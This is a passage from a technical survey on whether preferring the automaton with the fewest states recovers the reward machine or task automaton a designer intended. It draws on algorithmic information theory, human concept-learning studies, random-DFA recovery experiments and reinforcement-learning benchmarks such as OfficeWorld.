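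These are worst cases, and *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (2020) cites evidence that the double-exponential growth tends not to occur in practice. According to *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019), the smallest DFAs for many real specifications are rarely more than exponential in the length of the specification. This is reassuring for anyone compiling a formula, but a difference of one state or one node can still change what a tie-breaker selects.

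The number of states a task needs can depend even on the direction in which the automaton reads the trace. Suppose the task requires the tenth event from the end to be coffee. A nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states, because it can guess which coffee is tenth from the end and count from there. A DFA needs 1,024, because it has to remember which of the last ten events were coffee. If the DFA reads the trace backwards, it needs only 12. Once the events and the reading direction are fixed, the Myhill-Nerode theorem makes the minimum number of DFA states independent of how the machine is drawn.

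Temporal logic has the same problem. Pure-past logic (PPLTL), whose formulas describe a trace looking back from its end, can express exactly the same tasks as LTLf. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) notes that neither is always more compact, so which tasks count as simple can depend on the notation.

### The invariance theorem

The standard reply to such reversals comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A programming language is universal if it can run any program written in any other language, given a suitable interpreter. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal languages *U* and *V* there is a constant *C* such that, for every object *x*,

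|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ C,

where K_U(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program for *x* in *U*. The proof is short. Anyone with a program in *V* can turn it into a program in *U* by putting an interpreter for *V* in front. The interpreter has the same length whatever the object is, so it adds the same number of bits every time. The same argument works in the other direction, and *C* is the length of the longer interpreter.

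A constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters for an object whose description takes millions, but task automata are much smaller. The table code describes the three-state machine that ignores plants in 17.3 bits and the intended machine in 28. An interpreter for a practical programming language is far longer than either description, so two languages could rank these machines in opposite orders without contradicting the theorem.

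Such a pair is easy to build. Suppose a universal language gives the two machines the same lengths as the table code. We define a second language in which the program 1 produces the intended machine, and a program that starts with 0 runs the rest as a program in the first language. This second language is also universal. It adds at most one bit to the description length of any object and shortens the intended machine's description by 27 bits, so the theorem holds with *C* = 27. The intended machine now takes 1 bit and the smaller one takes 18.3. If we convert the lengths to prior probabilities, the odds change from about 1,700 to 1 against the intended machine to about 160,000 to 1 in its favour.

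More data does not necessarily remove the difference between notations. When a learner compares hypotheses that fit the data to different degrees, the gap in the bits needed to encode the data keeps growing and eventually exceeds any constant. But a tie-breaker compares machines that fit every label, so no such gap develops. The constant can therefore determine which of two machines is chosen until a new trace eliminates one.

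More basically, the reply also fails because neither DFAs nor LTLf formulas form a universal language. A DFA has finite memory, and its transition table cannot contain an interpreter that unpacks a shorter description. The gap in length between the two notations therefore has no upper limit. For ten errands in any order, the table code takes 103,424 bits, while the 29-node formula takes about 138 bits if each node names one of seven operators or twenty literals. With an eleventh errand, the table takes 249,856 bits and the formula about 155. The condition that a string has an even number of *a*'s has a short table but no LTLf formula.

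An engineer could switch to a universal language, despite the difficulty of computing shortest programs, but would still have to choose which one.

### Choosing the events

The choice of notation begins before the learner runs, when an engineer decides which events to record. If the labelling function outputs a single event for "entered the office with coffee", the coffee task takes three states instead of four, because the machine no longer needs a separate state for having the coffee. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the general problem with the invented colour word "grue", which applies to things examined before some date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Whether "all emeralds are green" is simpler than "all emeralds are grue" depends on which words we treat as basic.

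An engineer usually chooses events for good reasons, such as that a sensor detects them or that people care about them. A size measure that uses these events therefore benefits from the engineer's knowledge of the task. This is a more convincing defence of a notation than the invariance theorem, but it applies only in the domain for which the engineer chose the events.

The notation matters less if the learner can ask for more labels. Roy and Huang's learner starts from a smallest consistent formula but keeps every other consistent formula up to a size limit. It looks for a trace on which its current formula and another disagree, asks a teacher to label that trace, and discards any formula the label contradicts. With a simulated teacher, it identified all 36 target tasks. After ten initial traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels when it could ask about any trace, and 2.5 when it could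 ask only about traces possible in the environment.

Roy and Huang also tried four orders for choosing the next rival, only one of which put the smallest formulas first. When the learner compared all rivals, the order changed the average number of labels by at most 3 per cent. When it stopped after three rivals in a row had produced no question, the order mattered much more, and between 64 and 100 of 100 runs succeeded on unrestricted traces. The learner was also given the size of the target to within one node. Without that limit, it could not tell when it had considered enough formulas. It also could not learn a task that LTLf cannot express, however many answers it received.

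## Whether people find the same rules simple

Designers choose both the events in a task automaton and the task they mean it to represent. A tie-breaker based on simplicity will therefore recover the intended machine only if designers tend to mean tasks that are simple by the same measure. Psychologists and economists have compared many measures of simplicity with what people find easy to learn, remember or follow, but few have tested the number of states.

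### Rules about features

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman asked 215 people to learn categories of "amoebas" that differed in three or four two-valued features, such as the size and shading of the nucleus. For each category, participants saw all the members and non-members on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds and then classified every amoeba from memory. The categories covered 41 logically distinct types.

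Feldman measured each type by the number of literals in its shortest logical formula. People made more errors as this number rose, and fewer when the category was the smaller of the two groups on the screen. Together, the two factors explained about half the variation in accuracy. State counts don't capture the second factor, because swapping a machine's accepting and rejecting states leaves its size unchanged. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, also found that description length accounted well for how people learn both regular and irregular categories.

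Feldman did not test state counts, but they could not have explained any of these differences. If we turn each category into the task "find a member", all 41 types give a two-state DFA.

The results also give a reason to leave "exclusive or" out of a notation. Among the six types with three features and four members, people find it hardest to learn the one whose members have an even number of the features. Its shortest formula in Feldman's notation has ten literals, but with "exclusive or" it would need only three. However, formula length matches difficulty less exactly than it first appeared to. Feldman's heuristic gave six literals for another of the six types, but Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, write it with four. At that length it ties with a type that people find easier.

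Goodman and colleagues turn the preference for short formulas into a prior. Their model builds formulas by making random choices in a grammar, so each extra condition makes a formula less probable. In their example with four features, a rule with one condition is about 29,000 times as probable as a particular rule with four conditions.

Forty-seven students faced a task much like that of a learner with few traces. They saw five to eight labelled amoebas and then classified all 128 possible combinations of seven features. The model predicted their answers better than chance in 85 per cent of the 140 runs. Where people answered consistently, they mostly relied on rules about one or two features.

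Participants did not all choose between equally simple rules in the same way, however. One student's answers agreed 97 per cent of the time with a one-feature rule that got one of the five training examples wrong, although another one-feature rule fitted all five. Goodman and colleagues suggest that each person adopts one or a few rules at random, with probabilities that depend on simplicity and fit. If designers do the same, a learner that shares their preference for short rules could still pick a different rule from the one a particular designer has in mind.

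### Patterns in time

Task automata deal with sequences, so experiments on sequences are more relevant. In *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021) repeatedly played people a pattern made from two tones and measured how quickly and reliably they noticed a wrong tone. The team predicted each pattern's difficulty from its shortest description in a small language with the instructions "same" and "change" and nested repetition.

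Description length correlated with performance at 0.98 across ten patterns of 16 tones. In pooled data from 113 people and 88 patterns, it also predicted performance better than five other measures, including entropy and the number of symmetries.

One of Planton and colleagues' checks comes close to testing state count, though it was not among their rival measures. Four of the 16-tone patterns alternate between the tones in blocks of one, two, four or eight. A machine that repeats these patterns forever needs 2, 4, 8 or 16 states. All four patterns have the same length in Planton and colleagues' language, and people did about equally well on them. Adding each pattern's period to the statistical model did not improve its fit. The period is the number of states that such a machine needs, so state count added nothing detectable to description length. This evidence is suggestive rather than strong,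 because there were only ten patterns.

People did not always find the shortest description. The pattern ABBAAB can be described briefly as AB, BA, AB, but this splits up the pairs BB and AA. A version of the measure that keeps runs of identical tones together fitted the data better. For patterns of only six tones, description length had no effect once Planton and colleagues excluded the pattern that repeats a single tone, probably because people can remember six tones without compressing them. The traces in the coffee sample are even shorter, with at most two events.

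People also notice regularities that take many states to express. Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues, in *Subjective randomness as statistical inference* (2018), showed 40 students 128 sequences of eight coin flips and asked whether each came from a random process. They fitted four kinds of probabilistic automaton to the answers. One was a finite-state model, and the other three had an added memory that let them represent mirror images, exact repeats or both. The finite-state model fitted best for only 5 of the 40 students.

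A DFA that accepts only the eight-flip sequences whose second half mirrors the first needs 47 states, while one that accepts only the eight-flip sequences with an even number of heads needs 17. A learner that chooses the DFA with the fewest states would therefore prefer the even-number rule if both rules fitted its sample, although people found that rule the hardest of the six types of category.

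A measure based on short computer programs does not match people's judgements well either. This measure, calculated from the output of small Turing machines (simple general-purpose computers), had a correlation of 0.38 with students' answers when they saw all eight flips at once, compared with 0.83 for the best automaton model's predictions.

### Inferring a small machine

The experiment in *On the complexity of forming mental models* (Kendall and Oprea, 2024) comes closest to the problem of inferring a task automaton. Kendall and Oprea gave 99 people data from eight hidden machines, each with two or three states. For each machine, a participant saw 12 inputs (*a* or *b*) and the output (*x* or *y*) that followed each one. The participant then predicted the outputs for 12 more inputs, without feedback, and described the rule in words. Only one machine with fewer than four states fitted each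 set of data.

People got all 12 predictions right about 40 per cent of the time, which someone guessing at random would do once in 4,096 attempts. The rate varied from 76 per cent for the easiest machine to 5 per cent for the hardest, and the number of states did a poor job of explaining the differences. Kendall and Oprea report these results for three of the two-state machines:

| Rule | States | Transitions | Cases to distinguish | Predicted correctly | Described correctly |
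|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output alternates, whatever the input | 2 | 2 | 2 | 76% | 69% |
| Each input has its own output | 2 | 4 | 2 | 64% | 56% |
| *b* always gives the same output, *a* switches it | 2 | 3 | 3 | 35% | 20% |

The fourth column gives the number of cases a person has to tell apart to predict the next output. For the last rule, the three cases are *b*, *a* after *x*, and *a* after *y*. Across the eight machines, the best predictors of success were this number and the number of past inputs and outputs a person has to attend to, both with correlations above two-thirds. Entropy and the estimated length of the shortest program both had correlations well below one-half.

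Another 101 people saw data consistent with between 2 and 20 machines of two or three states, so they faced the same kind of tie as a task learner. Those who settled on a machine that fitted chose the simplest one by the two best measures more than two-thirds of the time, compared with less than a third for random choice. People also chose the simplest machine more often than chance under almost every other measure. In the first group, nobody seemed to describe a machine with more states than the true one. I think these results support a general preference for small machines, but not ranking them by state count.

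The table also shows that people could often follow a rule they could not describe. Psychologists have studied this gap since Arthur Reber's work on artificial grammars in 1967. In those experiments, people study strings generated by a simple random process, without knowing that the strings follow rules. They then judge whether new strings fit the rules. This measures how well people recognise the pattern, but not which of several grammars they would choose. For task learning, the gap suggests that a designer may find it easier to recognise a correct episode than to write down what makes it correct.

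Kendall and Oprea excluded all machines with a state that can never be left. The coffee task has two such states, one for success and one for irreversible failure, so their experiment cannot show how readily people infer a prohibition.

State count matters more when people carry out a rule themselves. Oprea (2020), in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, paid people to follow rules and measured how much they would give up to avoid following them again. One of Oprea's two-state rules was to choose *x* until an *a* appeared and *y* from then on. Kendall and Oprea describe the number of states as an important driver of the cost of following such rules.

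Banovetz and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, found that most people chose procedures with fewer states even when a more complex one would have earned them more. When a computer kept track of past events for them, they switched to the best procedure, which was also the most complex. A reward machine likewise keeps track of past events for an agent, and the designer does not have to carry out the task. The effort of tracking events may therefore not lead designers to choose tasks with fewer states.

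### Reading and correcting a formal task

An engineer could ask the designer whether the learned machine or formula is right, but this check is unreliable for formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, catalogues common misconceptions about temporal logic, such as leaving out "always". Somebody who writes ¬*d* to mean that the agent must never trample a plant has forbidden trampling only at the first step.

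In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann showed 62 people temporal-logic specifications for a game of capture the flag. The participants, some of them familiar with formal methods, had to judge whether each specification would keep the agent safe and let it finish the task. On average, they were right 45 per cent of the time. They tended to approve the specifications, so they did worse on the faulty ones.

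Automata may be easier to read. *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (Hammerschmidt, Lin and colleagues, 2016) points out that people can draw automata as diagrams, follow them one event at a time and generate example traces from them. It describes an automaton learned from a printer's control software, in which visual inspection was enough to spot deadlocks and helped to find bugs that the developers did not know about. This is encouraging for finding missing or unwanted dead states, but it is one case involving experts, with no comparison group. No published experiment appears to test how accurately people read reward machines, or which of several tied task automata they would say they meant.

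A person can also intervene while the algorithm is still building the machine. In *Human in the Loop*, Hammerschmidt, State and Verwer (2017) adapted a state-merging algorithm to show the current machine and a ranked list of possible merges. The user can choose a merge, undo one, force one or add a constraint that rules one out. Hammerschmidt et al. suggest that this helps experts use knowledge they have never put into words.

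In their worked example, the fully automatic version received 1,000 sequences from a known machine and returned the wrong machine. It had made two merges with an evidence score of zero, meaning the data neither contradicted nor supported them. When the user set a minimum score of 10 and repeated the earlier steps, the algorithm recovered the correct machine.

Unsupported merges are a particular problem for a fewest-states rule because each one makes the machine smaller. If the coffee learner receives *d* as a rejected trace, it can merge the state after *d* with the start state without contradicting any label. Trampling a plant then has no effect in the resulting machine. A person who knows what *d* stands for could forbid that merge.

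However, the worked example does not show how often people would make such corrections. Hammerschmidt and colleagues already knew the right answer, and they did not measure how much the interaction helped. The correction came from a threshold that the automatic version also accepts.

### What a bare automaton leaves out

A designer can use what they know about the world, but the people in the learning experiments mostly could not, because they saw letters, tones, coin flips and made-up amoebas. "Collect ten parcels" is a short instruction to anyone who can count, but a DFA needs 11 states for it. Someone who asks for coffee in the office expects the listener to know not to trample plants on the way, and may not think to say so. The spoken request then matches the three-state machine that ignores plants. None of these experiments tested such unstated prohibitions.

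One reply is that the designer already used some of this knowledge to choose the events, so a learner could reasonably give less weight to any machine that ignores trampled plants.

On the coffee sample, the vocabulary helps only a little. If success is final, 54 three-state machines fit, and only 6 of them ignore *d*, the event of trampling a plant. The other 48 treat it as progress, as success or as a setback the agent can recover from. People can therefore infer from the vocabulary that trampling a plant should change something, but not what it should change.

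A person would learn much more from the name of the event. A SAT solver receives only the symbol *d*, so it can't use the name. The language model in *L\*LM* can use it because the model works from a written description of the task.

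## Recovery experiments on randomly generated machines

Nobody can look up the task a person had in mind, so most direct tests of the fewest-states rule use a random automaton as the target. A researcher generates the automaton, samples labelled traces from it, finds a smallest machine that fits them and checks whether it matches the original. The researcher can also vary the amount of data.

### Twenty long strings

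The strongest result in favour of the rule, and one of the oldest, comes from Oliveira and Silva (2001), *Efficient Algorithms for the Inference of Minimum Size DFAs*. They generated 115 random machines with two possible inputs and two possible outputs. Removing redundant states left machines of 3 to 19 states. They drew five samples from each machine, each with twenty 30-letter strings. Their best program found a smallest machine for 468 of the 575 samples within half an hour each. In all but two of these cases, it was the original machine.

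These samples contain far more than twenty labels. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026), which uses a DFA version of the same benchmark, explains that each sample gives the machine's output for every prefix of every string. A sample can therefore contain up to 600 outputs, while a ten-state machine over two letters has only 20 transitions. Ulyantsev and colleagues probably found so many ties for the smallest machine because their strings had only one label each.

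The result also leaves out the 107 samples that the program could not solve in time. Most of these came from larger machines, for which twenty strings are relatively little data, so recovery might have been less reliable. Time is now less of an obstacle. The 2026 learner finished 1,805 of 1,900 samples from DFAs with 4 to 23 states within 200 seconds each, and an earlier SAT method by Heule and Verwer finished every sample from DFAs with up to 21 states. These figures count every sample a program solved, whether or not it recovered the original machine.

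### Many short examples or a few long ones

Hamza and Kunčak (2017), in *Minimal Synthesis of String To String Functions From Examples*, tested how often their solver, which looks for a machine with the fewest states, could recover a random machine from examples. The machines describe functions that turn one binary string into another of the same length. Each machine reads an input letter and an output letter together, and accepts the pair of strings only if the output is correct. Hamza and Kunčak generated 100 random machines with five states, one of them a dead state for wrong outputs. For each combination of 1 to 15 examples and lengths of 1 to 15 letters per example, they counted how many of the 100 machines the solver recovered. The table gives some of the results.

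| Examples | 2 letters | 3 letters | 4 letters | 5 letters | 10 letters | 15 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 35 | 64 | 64 |
| 10 | 0 | 34 | 59 | 72 | 80 | 84 |
| 15 | 0 | 51 | 83 | 87 | 87 | 88 |

The solver recovered 87 machines from fifteen examples of five letters each, but only 64 from five examples of fifteen letters each, although both sets contain 75 letters. A likely reason is that each new example restarts the machine and tests the transitions near the start state again, while the machine may stay in a few states for most of a long example.

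With 15 examples, recovery rises from 51 to 83 when the length of each example increases from three letters to four. The machines have four states, not counting the dead state, and Hamza and Kunčak conclude that examples should generally be at least as long as the number of states. Repeated examples may also contribute to the jump. Only eight binary strings have three letters, so 15 random draws produce about seven different strings on average, compared with about ten for four letters.

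The coffee task has a similar threshold. If the learner receives the correct labels for all 40 traces of up to three events, it needs four states to fit them, but 16 four-state machines do so. One is the intended machine. The other 15 each let the agent trample a plant in at least one situation and then start the task again. The four-event traces *dcco*, *ddco*, *doco* and *cdco* rule out all 15.

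No combination of number and length recovered more than 93 of the 100 machines, and this figure may be too high. To generate a target, Hamza and Kunčak gave their own tool a random sample and kept the result if it had five states. They acknowledge that this biases the selection. If the solver tends to fill in undetermined transitions in a particular way, the targets will contain the same choices, and the solver will be more likely to reproduce them.

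### Perfect scores from wrong machines

Many experiments measure a learned machine's accuracy on new traces instead of checking whether it is the target. In *Testing The Performance Of Minimal Models Trained On Sparse Data* (Pieters, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, 84 smallest machines labelled every test trace correctly, but 11 of them described a different language from the target.

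These machines appear to come from an experiment on ten-state targets with a single event. The traces averaged only 2.3 events, so they rarely reached the states furthest from the start. The test traces came from the same source and rarely reached those states either. With one event, two traces of equal length are identical, so a set of 100 such short traces must contain many repeats. A consistent machine gets a repeated trace right because it was already fitted to that trace.

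Accuracy fell from 99.1 per cent with one event to 90.5 per cent with two and 83.5 per cent with three, even though the traces grew longer. Each extra event adds ten transitions to a ten-state machine, but the number of traces stayed at 80 for training and 20 for testing.

With so little data, the smallest machines can do worse than a machine that rejects every trace. In another of Pieters's experiments, the targets had two events and ten states, only two of them accepting. The smallest machines labelled 68.2 per cent of the test traces correctly. A one-state machine that rejects everything would have scored 80 per cent, because 80 per cent of the traces in these data sets were rejected. This does not contradict the PAC bound, which requires 560 traces to guarantee an error below 10 per cent for machines of this size.

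### Smallest machines and merging heuristics

Pieters also compared the smallest machines with those from evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), a fast heuristic that greedily makes the merges best supported by the data. The smallest machines usually scored higher, and EDSM did better in only two cases.

Radu, in another Delft bachelor's thesis from June 2025, proved that it does not. One counterexample is a heuristic with the target built in. It returns a machine for repetitions of *abc* unless a trace contradicts that machine, in which case it runs EDSM. It needs only one accepted trace, *abc*, to return the right machine, while a fewest-states learner needs at least one accepted and one rejected trace.

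The heuristic is artificial, but the example shows that the data a learner needs depend on how well its defaults match the target. Radu then excluded such cases by fixing the heuristic as a standard form of EDSM and counting only samples for which the target is the smallest consistent machine. Under these definitions, the smallest sufficient samples are the same size for both methods. This is a best-case result because it assumes the heuristic's greedy choices turn out well. Radu expects exact minimisation to perform better on average.

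*DFA Learning* (Hristodorescu, 2025), also a Delft bachelor's thesis, made a comparison of this kind on targets with 9 to 13 states. EDSM received all the training traces, while the fewest-states solver received only half or a quarter of them. Half of the traces were accepted and half rejected, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

| Learner | Training traces used | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
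| EDSM | all | 80.6% |
| Smallest machine | half | 93.8% to 97% |
| Smallest machine | a quarter | 59.9% to 68.5% |

The ranges cover three ways of choosing the traces. With half the data, exact minimisation did much better than the heuristic did with all of it, but with a quarter this advantage disappeared. On the 11-state target, however, EDSM scored 97.6 per cent and the smallest machines from a random half of the traces scored only 89. The evidence comes from only 25 instances, five for each target size, and Hristodorescu did not report how many machines had the same language as their target.

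### Letting many machines vote

The StaMinA competition tested inference from sparse data on a larger scale. *A Framework for the Competitive Evaluation of Model Inference Techniques*, by Walkinshaw, Bogdanov and colleagues, describes its 100 random target machines, which had about 50 states each and 2 to 50 events. Entrants received labelled traces and had to label up to 1,500 new ones. In the sparsest problems, they received only an eighth of the full set of labelled traces.

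The organisers scored accepted and rejected traces separately and took the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, so that a learner could not score well by rejecting everything. In the coffee task, a machine that rejects everything labels 97 of the 121 traces with up to four events correctly, but its harmonic mean is zero because it mislabels every successful trace.

On the hardest problems, with 50 events and an eighth of the traces, EDSM scored 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Heule and Verwer, in *Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers*, raised this to 95 per cent and won the competition. They argue that preferring the smallest DFA does not suit software models, where many states allow completely different events. A learner can merge these states because the data contain few rejected traces to prevent it, and the resulting machine accepts far too many traces.

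They changed the bias by favouring merges between states that share events in accepted traces. They also forbade any merge that would add a new event to the accepted behaviour of a state they had already settled. When the remaining problem was small enough, a SAT solver completed the machine with as few extra states as possible.

Heule and Verwer still did not expect to find the target, because the data were too sparse. They added randomness to the merging, collected about 100 small machines for each problem and used their votes to classify the test traces. At first, a trace counted as accepted if half the machines accepted it. Lowering the threshold to 10 per cent solved more problems, which suggests that the individual machines now rejected too many traces. The best threshold ranged from about half in problems with two events to 1 per cent in one problem with 50 events.

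The rise from 52 to 95 per cent combines the effects of the new bias, the solver and the vote, so it does not show how much voting helped. The comparison also does not include the exact smallest machine, because EDSM is greedy and the full problems were too large for a SAT solver. The new bias worked best on targets with many events. With two events and an eighth of the traces, the score rose only from 66 to 75 per cent.

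Voting reduces the influence of the solver's arbitrary choices, but it cannot replace missing data. Suppose the 1,458 smallest machines for the coffee sample vote on *cco*, in which the agent gets a second coffee, and on *cdo*, in which it tramples a plant. Each trace receives 648 votes, or 44 per cent, so any threshold either accepts both the harmless variation and the harmful one or rejects both.

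### Random machines and human tasks

Success on random machines would be better evidence for the fewest-states rule if people's tasks resembled those machines. Walkinshaw and colleagues examined 20 models of software systems and found that most states had one or two incoming and outgoing transitions, while one or two states were hubs. Earlier competitions had connected states uniformly at random, so the StaMinA organisers wrote a new generator to imitate this uneven structure. The machines it produces are closer to real software, but they still do not represent people's goals.

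Random machines also rarely contain irreversible success or failure. Cheng (2026) notes in *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* that a random machine with *n* states and two letters has a state that loops on both letters with probability of order 1/*n*. With three events, such states are rarer still. The intended coffee machine has two of them, success and the dead state, but only about one in 700 random four-state transition tables has two or more. Experiments on random targets are therefore weak evidence of how well a learner infers prohibitions.

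In other ways, random targets may be unusually easy. *Random DFAs are Efficiently PAC Learnable* (Kontorovich, 2009) gives an efficient algorithm for learning automata in which a coin flip decides whether each state accepts, and cites growing evidence that random automata are much easier to learn than the hardest ones. With coin-flip labels, two states can often be told apart by their own labels or by the labels of the states reached after one more event. In the coffee task, only one state accepts, and telling the start state from the dead state takes two more events, *co*.

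Cheng proves that efficient learning is possible for almost all random transition tables, even if somebody chooses the accepting states afterwards. But the learner needs far more traces than is practical, and the proof only bounds its error on new traces of the same length.

Some tasks that people care about are much easier to learn than random machines. Hamza and Kunčak's solver learned the "exclusive or" of two binary strings from a single example of four letters. When given a single example for each of their 100 random targets, it recovered at most one target, whatever the example's length.

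The way researchers sample traces also matters. If all three coffee events are equally likely at each step, then in about one in four traces of 30 events the agent tramples a plant while carrying coffee to the office. A sample of twenty traces has about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing no such trace. But an agent that has already learned a route around the plants may never produce such a trace.

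## Recovery of designers' reward machines on standard benchmarks

Researchers usually test reward machine learners on hand-written tasks, so these tests could show how often a fewest-states learner recovers the designer's intended machine. But most tests measure only the agent's reward, which can be high even when the learned machine is wrong.

Many papers use the same few environments. OfficeWorld, the 9-by-12 office floor from the coffee task, also has mail to collect, four marked places (A to D) and decorations to avoid. CraftWorld is a Minecraft-based grid where the agent gathers materials and takes them to places such as a workbench. In WaterWorld, coloured balls drift around a box and the agent must touch them in the right order. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) uses a partially observable environment called the cookie domain, where the agent sees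 only the room it is in and must find a cookie in one of two other rooms.

### What the experiments compared

A successful experiment can have three outcomes. The learner may return the designed machine, apart from the names of its states. It may return a different machine that gives the same rewards on every attainable trace, or one that is wrong on some attainable trace but still leads to good returns. For example, if no plant stands on the shortest route to the office, an agent trained on a machine that ignores plants can still earn the full reward.

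| Experiments | Tasks and runs | Designed machine | Learned machine | Data | Outcome shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 9 tasks, 10 runs each | Drawn for the driving task only | One diagram per task | Number of counterexamples not reported | Good returns; same rewards on attainable traces in one driving run |
| Corazza and colleagues | 2 tasks, 10 runs per algorithm | 5 states for mining; farming not reported | Not reported | Number of counterexamples not reported | Good returns |
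| Shehab and colleagues | 2 tasks, 15 and 30 trials | 3 and 4 states | The same, apart from names | An expert's policy after histories of 9 to 13 steps | Same machine |
| Toro Icarte and colleagues | 3 tasks, 30 runs each | 4 states for the cookie domain; others not reported | At most 10 states; actual number not reported | 200,000 random steps, plus later traces | Good returns |

Xu and colleagues used the driving task, four office tasks and four tasks in a Minecraft-style grid. All eight grid tasks are sequences of two or four steps, such as "office, coffee, office, mail". If visiting a place before its turn has no effect, a two-step sequence needs three states and a four-step one needs five, including a final state that gives no further reward. The office task descriptions don't mention decorations, so the office experiments are poor evidence of whether the learner can infer a prohibition.

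Xu and colleagues' agent reached an optimal policy within 100,000 training steps in the driving task and 400,000 in the Minecraft tasks. The two methods it was compared with stayed near zero reward for two million steps in the driving task and reached half the optimal reward within 600,000 steps in the Minecraft tasks. One of these methods stores which events have occurred, but not in what order or how often. Four of the eight grid tasks include the same event twice, so this record cannot fully show the agent's progress. The results therefore show that storing the order of events helps, but many machines other than the designed one can also do this.

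A correct machine also does not guarantee high returns. Corazza and colleagues compared their learner, which had to infer the machine, with a hierarchical method that was given the structure of the designed machine. The hierarchical agent earned significantly less. Returns depend on how an agent learns its policy as well as on the machine it uses.

A comparison with handwritten machines separates these effects better, because both agents can learn their policies in the same way. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues made this comparison for ISA in grid and continuous environments, and found that agents with learned automata eventually earned about as much reward as agents with handwritten ones. Parac and colleagues found the same with noisy sensors. The learned machines were therefore good enough for the training tasks, but they may still have differed from the handwritten ones.

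### Exact recovery from an expert's behaviour

The clearest case of exact recovery comes from Shehab and colleagues, whose learner must infer the events as well as the machine. Both tasks take place on a 16-square grid. In one, a robot repeatedly picks up an item and drops it off while avoiding a danger zone. In the other, it patrols four rooms in a fixed order.

The learner receives an expert's action probabilities after each possible history of up to nine steps, but no rewards. If the expert acts differently in the same square after two histories, the machine must be in different states after them, and the SAT formula includes this as a constraint. For the patrol task, 36 solutions remained. They were all the same machine, with six ways to name the states and six to name the events. The 12 solutions that remained for the pickup task also differed only in their names.

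The patrol task produced about 414 million pairs of histories that the machine had to separate. To reduce this number, Shehab and colleagues developed a method that selects the pairs on which the remaining candidates are most evenly divided. In the pickup task, it isolated the correct machine in all 15 trials by a depth of 12 steps. In the patrol task, it did so by 13 steps in 29 of 30 trials when it compared 200 candidates at a time, and in 25 of 30 when it compared 100. Choosing pairs at random left an average of 378 candidates.

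These recovery rates for designed tasks do not measure how well the fewest-states rule works, because the formula takes the number of states as given. The method also uses an expert's full policy, which contains far more information than a few rewarded episodes, and it recovers only the transitions and events, leaving the rewards to a separate step. The experiments show that enough data can single out a designed machine, but not that a learner should choose the smallest machine when several fit the data.

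### Why papers claim agreement only on attainable traces

In Xu and colleagues' driving task, the learned machine differed from the designed one only on traces that cannot occur. For example, one state of the designed machine means that the car is on an ordinary road. A car that stops there stays on that road, so it cannot stop and reach a priority road in the same step. A complete machine needs a transition for that combination of events, even though it never occurs in an episode.

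Most of a machine's transitions can be untestable in this way. OfficeWorld has eight kinds of event, and in principle any subset of them could occur on one step, giving 256 possible inputs. If every event has its own square, only nine inputs occur, one for each event and one for an empty square. A four-state machine then has 1,024 transitions, of which at most 36 can be tested on the map. The other 988 depend on the tie-breaker, so it would be unreasonable to require the learner to match the designer on all of them. Exact recovery is a much more realistic aim for Shehab and colleagues' patrol machine, which has only four events, one per step, and therefore 16 transitions.

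A researcher who knows the environment can easily check whether two machines agree on attainable traces. A program can run both machines together and list every reachable combination of the agent's position and the two machines' states. The machines agree if they give the same reward for every possible step from every listed combination. On the office floor, two three-state machines have at most 108 × 3 × 3 = 972 combinations, so the check takes a fraction of a second.

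The same argument limits how long an episode must be to reveal an error. If a path to a disagreement visits the same combination twice, we can cut the loop between the two visits and still reach the disagreement. Shehab and colleagues use this kind of cut to prove how much history their learner needs. For two three-state machines on the office floor, cutting loops shows that any disagreement on an attainable trace appears on some trace of at most 972 steps. Xu and colleagues' 1,000-step episodes were long enough for that, although their theorem requires far longer ones. For two five-state machines the limit is 2,700 steps, so 1,000-step episodes would be too short for the guarantee.

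### Conditions that the training map never tests

A machine can agree with the designer's on every attainable trace and still lack a condition that matters elsewhere. This can happen in OfficeWorld because an episode ends when the agent delivers the coffee or steps on a decoration, so a decoration is always the last event in its trace. If a delivery earns 1 and everything else earns 0, that last event also earns nothing.

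A learner that finds the smallest machine will return one with two states, "no coffee" and "has coffee". No two-state machine that fits the data can represent the rule that stepping on a decoration ruins the task for good, because it can still reward a later delivery from either state.

More training cannot restore the rule against stepping on decorations, because every episode ends when the agent steps on one. The agent still learns to avoid decorations, since it can't earn a reward once the episode ends. But the rule is then part of the environment, not the machine. If an engineer transfers the machine to a robot whose episodes continue after it tramples a plant, the robot will still get its reward for the delivery, which dead-end labels would prevent.

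Other missing conditions are harmless on the training map, and leaving them out can even help. The coffee machine that Parac and colleagues wrote by hand has an edge from the start state directly to the success state, for a square that contains both the coffee and the office. If the map has no such square, a learner biased toward short rules can omit this edge, and its machine will still agree with the designed one on every attainable trace.

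But the missing edge changes how the agent learns. Parac and colleagues add a bonus for getting closer to success. Each state's value is the number of states minus the length of the shortest path to success, and in their example the bonus is 0.9 times the new state's value, minus the old state's value. With the direct edge, the start and "has coffee" are both one step from success in a four-state machine, so both have the value 3. Fetching coffee then gives 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3, the same as staying at the start. Without the edge, the start has the value 2 and fetching coffee gives 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, so the less complete machine gives the agent more useful guidance on this map.

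### The cookie domain

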